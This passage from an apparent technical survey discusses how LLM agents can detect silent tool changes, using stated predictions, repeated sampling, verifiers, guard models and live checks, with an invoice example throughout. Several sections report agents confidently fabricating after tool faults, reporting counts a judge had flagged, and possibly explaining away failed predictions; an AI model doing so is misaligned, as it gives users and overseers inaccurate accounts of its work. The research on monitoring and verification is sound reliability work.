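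The best place to read the activations is probably just before the agent's next message, when the model has seen the whole result and can still act on it. If the probe works there, the tester can steer along its direction to see whether the agent becomes more likely to look up the documentation. The tester should report results separately for runs in which the agent never mentions the odd total, because a person reading its messages would miss those cases.

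## Having the agent state what it expects before it acts

Reading an expectation from a model's activations requires access to the model and a trained probe. Asking the agent what it expects is simpler and also works with closed models. If the invoice agent writes down the total it expects before it calls the tool, the harness can compare that prediction with the result. Evidence that stating predictions helps is limited, because most systems that use predictions also add memory or extra planning. No published experiment appears to compare otherwise identical agents with and without stated predictions after an unannounced rule change.

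### From prediction to diagnosis

The invoice agent could work through these steps:

1. It writes down the action and a prediction that the result could contradict: "I will send the amount 120, and the returned total will read 120.00."
2. The harness saves the prediction and runs the call.
3. A program or a model compares the two and records a match, a mismatch or no verdict.
4. After a mismatch, the harness blocks further invoices until the agent has looked for the cause, here the switch to cents.
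5. The agent corrects the invoice and again predicts a total of 120.00.

The wording of a prediction determines which faults the prediction can reveal. The table shows three predictions applied to the three versions of the switch from dollars to cents.

| Prediction | The tool rejects the call | "status ok, total 1.20" | "status ok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call will succeed | Mismatch | Match | Match |
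| The returned total will read 120.00 | Mismatch | Mismatch | No verdict |
| The client's page will show $120.00 due | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |

Predicting "The call will succeed" doesn't reveal the unsignalled fault, because the call would succeed in either unit. The second prediction does, because its figure comes from the user's request. The third works even when the tool returns no total, but the agent has to open the client's page to check it.

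An inconclusive result shouldn't count as a match with what the agent expected. The system in *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats a test as inconclusive if its outcome is missing or ambiguous. Such a result gives the invoice agent a reason to make another query.

Some of an action's effects never appear in the tool's response. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, give the example of an office system in which assigning an asset to an employee also changes the asset's priority, which makes a later transfer violate company policy. An agent that predicted only the response would find that its prediction matched, and would miss the change in priority. The paper's agent instead predicts how each action will change the records. A second agent later compares these predictions with the feedback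 and proposes what the system's hidden rules might be, and a third agent tests those rules in a fresh copy of the environment.

A prediction is also useful after a timeout, because the agent, or a wrapper like the one in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, can check for the predicted result before retrying.

### Which actions, how much detail and who compares

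Stating a prediction is most useful before actions that are hard to undo, before the first call to a tool, and before calls whose results later steps rely on. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication. The fabrications began when the agent accepted faulty data when it first arrived, before any retry. This is a reason to check each important result as it arrives, including results of calls that only read data.

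Predicting a whole response is too hard. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to predict the next observation in two text-based environments. Without help from memory, the models predicted the exact text in only 0.4% to 7.6% of cases. A harness that required an exact match would flag a mismatch at almost every step. The invoice agent should predict only the fields that would differ if its assumption were false, and the comparison should treat "120", "120.00" and "$120" as equal.

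The model that made the prediction has the most information about the task, but when it compares the prediction with the result, it can also generate a justification for its own mistake. A second model can compare a free-text prediction with the result. For a numerical prediction, a few lines of code use less compute than a model and are more consistent.

A mismatch between an agent's prediction and the result needs to have consequences, no matter who makes the comparison. Dip and colleagues gave a judge model the results of consistency checks on database counts. The judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. When the flag was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. When the harness withheld counts that failed the checks, wrong answers from seven open models fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then said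 that they couldn't determine the count. The checks didn't use the agents' own predictions, but an agent could ignore a failed prediction just as easily.

### Early results from PreAct

*PreAct* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction using only prompts. Before seeing each result, the agent listed several possible outcomes and how it would handle each one. If the real result differed, the agent had to reflect and plan again. The baseline was ReAct, a standard prompt in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. The table gives scores on the test tasks for ReAct, then PreAct.

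| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 10.0 → 18.0 | 68.0 → 78.0 |
| Operating system | 16.7 → 20.1 | 37.5 → 43.1 |
| Database | 39.3 → 45.7 | 51.3 → 51.3 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 11.0 → 14.1 | 29.0 → 24.9 |

In one database task, both agents used a column name that didn't exist. The PreAct agent looked up the real names, while the ReAct agent repeated the error.

The household comparison does not separate the effect of prediction from the effect of extra thinking. Its PreAct prompt required a thought on every turn, while its ReAct prompt instructed the agent to think when necessary and "try to act directly more". The operating-system prompts are better matched because both required a thought before each action.

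Another experiment on the operating-system tasks suggests that comparing predictions with results contributed little to PreAct's gain over ReAct. Fu and colleagues kept the PreAct prompt but deleted earlier predictions from the agent's history, so it couldn't look back at them. GPT-4 still scored 40.9%, compared with 37.5% for ReAct. Keeping the latest prediction raised the score to 42.3%, or about two more successes in 144 tasks, and keeping all of them raised it to 43.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from writing the predictions, perhaps because this made the agent think through its options.

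### How WorldEvolver learns from mismatches

WorldEvolver, the system that Zhang and colleagues introduced, adds a world model, meaning a model that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. In their tests of complete agents, one language model played both roles. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The system retrieves the most similar past actions and what followed them.
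3. The world model predicts the next observation from the situation, the draft, these examples and a list of learned rules.
4. If the world model is confident enough, the agent sees the prediction and chooses its action again. Otherwise it chooses without one.
5. If the action has changed, the world model makes a new prediction, so that the comparison concerns the action the agent really takes.
6. The harness runs the action and stores the result as a new example.
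7. A model converts the prediction and the observation into simple facts, such as "fridge 1 is open". If the facts differ, a critic model writes a rule to improve later predictions.

Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the prediction's *n* tokens:

*q* = exp((log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a *q* of 0.6. The thresholds were much higher, often around 0.99999, but they filtered out few predictions. Judging by the published counts and the limits on attempts and steps, Gemma 4 26B received a prediction on at least 81% of its steps in every setting. High confidence evidently didn't mean high accuracy, since the same model's predictions were exactly right only about half the time in a separate test.

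WorldEvolver made predictions much more accurate. For Gemma 4 26B, exact matches rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments. Most of the gain came from stored examples of past results. The model scored 47.2% and 34.7%, respectively, with stored examples but no learned rules, compared with 7.5% and 2.7% with rules alone.

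Task success changed much less. The table gives the percentage of tasks an agent solved at least once in five attempts, first without a world model and then with WorldEvolver. ReflAct is a version of ReAct in which the agent also reflects on its goal before acting.

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, ReAct | 23.9 → 26.1 | 44.4 → 52.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B, ReflAct | 26.1 → 27.6 | 42.2 → 50.0 |
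| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 49.3 → 50.7 | 65.6 → 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 50.0 → 47.0 | 60.0 → 63.3 |

The confidence intervals overlap in all eight comparisons. The first gain, from 23.9% to 26.1%, is three tasks out of 134. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model gains less because it can already work out the effects of many actions for itself.

WorldEvolver uses a mismatch to improve later predictions, but it also doesn't diagnose the mismatch before the agent's next step. It may be slow to drop stored rules after the environment changes. Each rule starts with a score of 1. Every observation that contradicts the rule lowers its score by 1 divided by the number of stored rules, and the world model keeps using the rule until the score reaches zero. With 20 stored rules, a new rule survives 19 contradictions. The test environments' rules were fixed, so the results don't show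 how much this delay matters.

### Predictions under a silent rule change

The EvoBelief study comes closest to testing this. Its agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, has to unlock a door in a small grid world and lift a box in the next room. It can choose from three keys. The red key matches the door but never works. Only the blue key works for the first 20 episodes, and only the green key works for the next 20. The agent isn't told about the switch.

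Two of the three versions add another hidden rule. In one, the agent can lift the box only if the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the other, it has to unlock the door and then open it in a separate step with empty hands. The table gives the percentage of episodes solved before and after the switch.

| System | Hidden box rule | Hidden door rule | Easier control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions without learned rules | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 48 → 50 |
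| WorldEvolver | 0 → 0 | 7 → 17 | 20 → 27 |
| EvoBelief | 62 → 95 | 78 → 82 | 83 → 78 |

EvoBelief responds to a mismatch by forming hypotheses, which it must then test. A reusable rule needs support from separate episodes, objects and tests, not just the observation that prompted the hypothesis. Later counterexamples narrow the rule or remove it. For example, when the blue key stopped working, the system dropped its old rule and began testing again.

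The invoice agent could test its hypotheses in the same way. A total of 1.20 might mean that the field takes cents or that this client has a 99% discount. The agent could send 5000 for a test client with no discount. The total should be 50.00 if the field takes cents and 5000.00 if it takes dollars.

All three systems in the table make predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating them. It does suggest that predictions are of little use unless the agent can learn from them. When Wang and colleagues removed either the experiments or the learned rules, EvoBelief did no better than the first system in the table. WorldEvolver rarely succeeded even before the switch, so its low scores afterwards don't show that it kept following an old rule. The versions with a hidden box or door rule used settings from EvoBelief's development, but EvoBelief still solved 69.6% of episodes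 on new settings, compared with 1.3% for predictions without learned rules.

The same study roughly compares agents that make predictions with agents that don't, in environments that don't change. The agent that made predictions but learned no rules beat plain ReAct by 9 points on ALFWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 12 on ScienceWorld with GPT-5.4. It did 9 points worse on ScienceWorld with Haiku and 1.5 points worse on ALFWorld with GPT-5.4. Prediction alone had no consistent benefit.

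### Replanning when results diverge

Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *WebATLAS*, use a mismatch to trigger a new plan. Before the test, their web agent explores each site and records what every action led to. During a task, it replans if

distance(observed page, expected page) > *ε*

where *ε* is a threshold. The expected page comes from these records, so it is based on something the site really did. For an action that the agent never explored, the records return only a generic placeholder, which is little use as a prediction. The formula also leaves open how to measure the distance between two pages. A new banner could change more text than a wrong total.

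On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, WebATLAS succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the agent it builds on. Adding only the summarized records to the original agent raised its score to 57.4%, and adding only a planner raised it to 50.9%. If these two gains add up, they account for 12.5 of the 15.1 points. The other 2.6 points, or about four tasks, would come from simulating actions in advance and replanning combined. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the mismatch trigger separately.

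In *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer examines the agent's plan before the agent acts, but the agent does not predict each result. The reviewer looks for three errors that were common in earlier runs: failing to check every requirement, choosing an unsuitable tool, and checking content superficially. The agent revises a faulty plan and can replan later if it gets stuck.

| Version, with GPT-4.1 | Tasks solved on GAIA |
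|---|---|
| Original agent | 46.1% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.3% |
| PreFlect without replanning | 51.5% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% |

GAIA is a set of research-style questions that require tools. These gains come from planning and from lessons learned on other tasks, so they aren't evidence that predicting tool results helps. The replanning was only partly a response to surprises, because the harness forced a new plan at steps 6 and 12 if the agent hadn't recently made one. For the invoice agent, such a review might add the step "check the total" but wouldn't specify what the total should be.

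### Training agents to predict observations

Training can also make a model better at predicting results without requiring it to write predictions down. ECHO does this by adding a second term to the training objective:

loss = loss on actions + *λ* × average surprisal of the terminal's output

The first term comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. With *λ* at 0.05, adding ECHO's second term raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 2.7% to 5.2%, and Qwen3-14B's from 5.2% to 10.8%. A model that had already learned from expert demonstrations improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%.

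Setting *λ*, the weight on prediction, as high as 0.2 could make training collapse, leaving agents that produced predictable but useless output. Shrivastava and colleagues also continued training one model on prediction alone, with no reward for success. Its success rate rose by 4 to 10 points on three sets of tasks and fell by 4 on a fourth. They suspect that output on the fourth set revealed less about which commands would help.

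In AGNI's tests, this training more than doubled Qwen3-8B's success on changed tasks, which is the best evidence that it helps when conditions change. But an agent trained this way doesn't write down a prediction that a harness could check.

### How stated predictions can fail

An agent can make its predictions too vague to be proved wrong. PreAct's operating-system and database prompts ask for "HIGH LEVEL" outcomes, and the agent may list several. A list containing "the invoice goes through" and "the tool returns an error" covers almost any result, so the agent would rarely have to reflect. A harness can reject predictions that don't name a field and a value. It can also require the agent to state beforehand what result would count against its assumption, as EvoBelief does. None of these studies measured how often agents' predictions were too vague.

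An agent can also reinterpret a mismatch as success, for example by deciding that the tool displays totals in hundreds of dollars. No study appears to have measured how often agents explain away their own failed predictions. But Dip and colleagues found that agents can take a warning seriously and still answer. After a warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, although individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. The invoice agent needs a similar option, such as a status line for reporting an unresolved mismatch.

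Writing a prediction might also commit the agent to it. The household agents in *Seeing Isn't Believing* formed strong, wrong beliefs after acting and kept them despite the contrary result. They hadn't written predictions, so this is only indirect evidence. Wrong predictions can do harm. When Zhang and colleagues tested a method that simulates up to five steps ahead, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 50.0% to 30.6% in one setting. But keeping old predictions in the context slightly helped GPT-4 on PreAct's operating-system tasks. A harness could save the prediction and show the agent only whether it matched the result, but nobody seems to have compared this with keeping the prediction in the context.

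The overhead depends on the design. PreFlect raised the cost of running GAIA from $46.31 to $54.48, or about 18%. With Gemma 4 26B, WorldEvolver took 1.48 seconds per prediction, compared with 1.05 for a prediction without memory, and the agent also had to choose each action twice. EvoBelief used some steps for experiments but needed fewer steps per task on ALFWorld than the version without learned rules, because it avoided repeating failed actions.

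For the invoice agent, predicting one number and comparing it with the result in code would take almost no extra computation. Investigating false alarms would take more. If the tool adds 10% sales tax, it will return 132.00 for a correct $120 invoice, and the mismatch will trigger an investigation, but the agent can then include the tax in its next prediction.

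## Checking assumptions with repeated samples and separate verifiers

An agent that predicts a total of 120.00 and gets 1.20 can still explain the difference away. One safeguard is to ask the same model several times and look for disagreement. Another is a verifier, a separate program or model that checks the agent's work. Either can fail if it relies on the same assumption that misled the agent.

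### Sampling several next actions

Self-consistency began as a way to answer single questions. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and software keeps the most common answer. A harness can use the same idea to warn that an agent may have missed something:

1. After the tool returns "status ok, total 1.20", save the agent's context.
2. Sample five next messages from that context, without running any tool calls they contain.
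3. Group the messages by meaning. "Read the tool's documentation" and "look up the unit of the amount field" belong together.
4. Measure how much the groups disagree.
5. If they disagree, gather more evidence before the agent acts.

Suppose that, out of five samples, three bill the next client, one opens the documentation and one looks for a discount. The largest group contains 60% of the samples. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) lists semantic entropy among the standard measures of disagreement in meaning. The semantic entropy of these samples is about 1.4 bits, and it would be 0 if all five agreed.

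A majority vote would bill the next client and discard the two samples that noticed something odd. If each sample independently misses the change with probability 0.4, a majority of the five will miss it 32% of the time, but all five will miss it only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). A harness that investigates whenever at least one sample flags a problem would catch 99% of changes. It would also raise more false alarms. If each sample wrongly flags 5% of normal steps, at least one of the five will flag 23% of them.

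### What agreement is worth

The 1% depends on the samples being independent. Suppose that in 30% of cases all samples share the same false assumption, and that in the rest each misses the change independently with probability 0.4. Then

P(all five miss) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.31

Taking more samples hardly helps, because the chance that they all miss a change can't fall below 30%. Each sample also does worse on average in this scenario, missing 58% of changes, but that doesn't cause the 30% minimum. If the samples did better in the other cases, so that each still missed 40% overall, all five would still miss the same change 30% of the time.

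Agreement among samples shows that the model makes an assumption consistently. This doesn't prove the assumption true, but it is still some evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tool has changed, and the samples never raise false alarms. If none of the five samples flags a change, the chance falls to 0.05% if the samples are independent, but only to 1.6% if they share the assumption.

### Why samples share errors

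Samples from the same history share any mistakes in it. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about repeated readings of one line of reasoning. If the invoice agent has already written that the tool displays totals in hundreds of dollars, that sentence will be in the context for all five samples.

Reasoning can also make a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On one set of math problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions that the models mostly got wrong, by a factor of 2.7 on average. The models answered single questions, so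 the effect on agents could differ.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of models acting as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one.
- In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), the rate at which two models agreed on a false claim was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% across them. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts, the rate was slightly higher across families.
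- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model got wrong. The two chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as expected by chance.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes an error much like the invoice agent's, in which four models all gave an energy in kilojoules per mole when the answer key required kilojoules per gram.

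### Disagreement between whole runs

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had agents answer each of 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using tools to search for and retrieve documents. The table compares a single run, a majority vote of three runs, and a policy of answering only when all three runs agree.

| Model | One run correct | Majority correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions answered under that policy |
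|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting across runs barely helped, but declining to answer when runs disagreed helped three of the four models. Disagreement detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, partly because it tracked the difficulty of the questions. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, Claude's consistency no longer predicted its accuracy. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent took nearly the same steps every time and was usually wrong, so there was little disagreement to flag the errors.

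Mehta's agents started each run from scratch and used tools that only read data. An agent that sends invoices can't safely repeat whole runs, because each one would send another invoice. Mehta's tools also never changed, so these results don't show how often disagreement between runs would reveal a broken assumption.

*UProp* (2025) uses up to ten samples to estimate how uncertainty carries over from one step to the next. On operating-system tasks, its AUROC was 2.3 to 9.2 points higher than that of existing methods. However, samples may disagree because the user's request was vague, even though the tool works as before. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that ambiguous tasks were the main reason repeated runs diverged, and that 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps.

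### Verifiers and the evidence they use

Verifiers have access to different information. The table applies three of them to an agent that tells its user "I sent a $120 invoice" after the field has switched to cents.

| Evidence | The tool returned "status ok, total 1.20" | The tool returned only "status ok" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's text alone | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong |
| The full record of actions and results | Can see that 1.20 contradicts $120 | Finds nothing wrong |
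| A fresh look at the client's page | Finds $1.20 due | Finds $1.20 due |

No published study appears to have compared all three on the same failures, but separate results suggest that the agent's text is the weakest evidence. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence after each run. These ratings detected wrong answers hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55. Disagreement between runs was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 on the same questions.

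A verifier with the full record can compare an agent's claims with the results, as FaithDetector does for coding agents, but it has more trouble noticing what the agent failed to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guard models, which monitor agents for safety problems. The paper defines an obligation as a safety-critical action that the agent still has to perform, such as removing a secret key it used and left exposed. The invoice agent has a similar duty to cancel the $1.20 invoice after sending a correct one.

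Their benchmark contains 240 records of real runs by coding agents. Half of the records have one to five unfulfilled obligations, and the rest have none. Of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the most unfulfilled obligations, 49.0%. It gave a complete and correct list for only 9.2% of the records with unfulfilled obligations, and raised a false alarm on 20.8% of those without any. The three existing models built as guards found at most 5.6% of the obligations.

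Older obligations were harder to find. On average, five models found 42.8% of obligations when the earliest one arose within the last four actions, but 25.5% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end. A verifier that reads the record only at the end may therefore miss an early mistake, even though the evidence is in its context.

Feng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 synthetic examples. The resulting guard found 57.5% of the obligations. They used it to advise a Qwen3.8-27B coding agent on 186 tasks, when the agent first tried to finish each one.

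| Advice | Programs that worked | Programs that worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| A reminder to recheck safety | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| Obligations listed by Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| Obligations listed by the trained guard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

Naming the missing action helped much more than a general reminder. With the trained guard's advice, the agent secured 16 of the 39 working but unsafe programs and broke three of the others.

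### A fresh look at the environment

Even a complete record can't show a change that happened after the last observation. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and stores it. The number later passes to somebody else. The agent's note accurately records what it saw, but following it now sends money to a stranger.

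Ren and Zhang built 787 tasks of this kind in AppWorld and had an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B attempt each one six times. After the third attempt, they silently changed the data that determined the right answer or action. They also ran a parallel set without the change. In one version, the agent stored each result together with the facts it depended on, and software checked those facts in the live database before reusing the result. The table gives success on the last three attempts for the 700 tasks in the main test.

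| Method | Data unchanged | Data changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Memory without checks | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Memory with live checks | 80.7% | 70.6% |

The live checks preserved most of the benefit of memory when nothing changed. After a change, they prevented most of the damage, and the agent with checks used about 26% fewer resources per success than the agent without memory.

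In tasks that required an action, the agent with unchecked memory acted on the wrong target, such as by paying the wrong person, in 143 of 849 attempts after the change, compared with one for the agent with live checks. The unchecked agent completed slightly more of these tasks (43.3% against 40.6%), so a tester who looked only at success would have preferred it.

Ren and Zhang wrote the checks for each type of task in the 700 tasks by hand, so they knew which facts mattered. On 87 other tasks, a model wrote the checks. The success rate after a change was 55.9% on those tasks, almost the same as without memory (55.2%), although the cost per success was 23% lower. Every change in the main test also altered the correct result, which makes unchecked memory look worse than it would if most changes were irrelevant.

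### What a needless intervention costs

An agent may correct an error before any verifier intervenes. Duan and colleagues recorded 1,403 errors, and agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) unaided. The recovery rate was 54.8% for tasks in browsers and desktop programs and 32.8% for a separate set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the first group and three in the second, but some took dozens.

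Duan and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict, when an error occurred, that the agent would not recover. Their best method found 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the agent's model, and about 30% of its warnings were about errors that the agent later fixed. They gave the method the location of each error, so a system that also has to find the errors would probably do worse. They didn't intervene in any run, so their study doesn't measure how much harm a needless warning does.

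*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from one kind of unneeded check. The researchers paused a Qwen3-14B agent during household tasks in ALFWorld and continued each run in two branches from the same state. In one branch, the harness added a "look" action and showed the agent the result. Of 93 tasks in which the agent had correct observations and would have succeeded without the look, six failed because of it, a drop of 6.5 percentage points. When the agent had just received an outdated observation, the look raised success by 7.5 points, but the confidence interval (−3.2 to 18.3) includes zero.

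In a related test, looking turned ten failed tasks into successes. Eight of these also succeeded when the harness looked but hid the result from the agent, so the benefit didn't come only from fresh information. Evidently, any interruption can change what an agent does next, for better or worse.

Xiao and colleagues got better results with a more selective policy. They trained small models to predict whether a task would succeed with and without the look, and intervened only when the look seemed worthwhile. Success rose from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 test runs, and the policy never interrupted a run whose observations were correct.

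In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. Their critic, a small model trained to predict failure, had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that failure was likely. With MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent, success on HotpotQA fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. The largest gain for any model in the full tests was 2.8 points, on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed without help.

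They explain the difference with a simple formula. If *p* is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins, then

change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In a pilot on ALFWorld, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%. With a failure rate of 89%, the formula gives a gain of 4.5 points. An agent with the same two rates that failed only 30% of the time would lose 36 points.

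Vasudev and colleagues warned the agent that it would probably fail but didn't specify what was wrong. Feng and colleagues' guard identified the missing action and caused little harm. The tasks and models differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a verifier should report specific evidence, such as "the client's page shows $1.20 due". The harness can also run the check outside the agent's context and interrupt the agent only if it finds a mismatch.

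### When to recheck

A fresh check is most justified just before an action that is hard to undo. The invoice agent should confirm the unit and the client's address immediately before it sends an invoice, because either could change after an earlier check.

A long gap since the last check is another reason to recheck, and agents are poor at judging when the gap matters. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, gave 18 models conversations that ended with a question the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. People had judged which was better, given the time that had passed. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model agreed with these judgments more than 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed example rules helped some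 reasoning models, such as o3, and training helped all the models that received it. These results are for 2025 models. A harness can avoid relying on the model's judgment by setting an expiry time for each kind of fact.

Remembered facts can also become outdated without a long gap. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize that a stored memory is no longer valid and act accordingly. The best model scored 55.2%, and models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. A note that "amount" means dollars should therefore include where and when the agent learned this, so that the harness can check the source again.

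Rechecking is worthwhile when it takes less effort than it saves. Suppose that recomputing a result takes 12 steps, reusing a stored one takes one step, and the stored result is still valid 80% of the time. Checking the stored result first then saves steps on average if the check takes fewer than 0.8 × 11, or 8.8, steps. A longer check can be worthwhile before a payment, because this calculation doesn't include the harm of acting on a false fact.

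A recheck covers only the facts it examines. To save effort, Ren and Zhang had some checks confirm only the top few items in a ranking, such as a user's most-played songs. They point out that these checks can miss a song that jumps from far down the list to first place.
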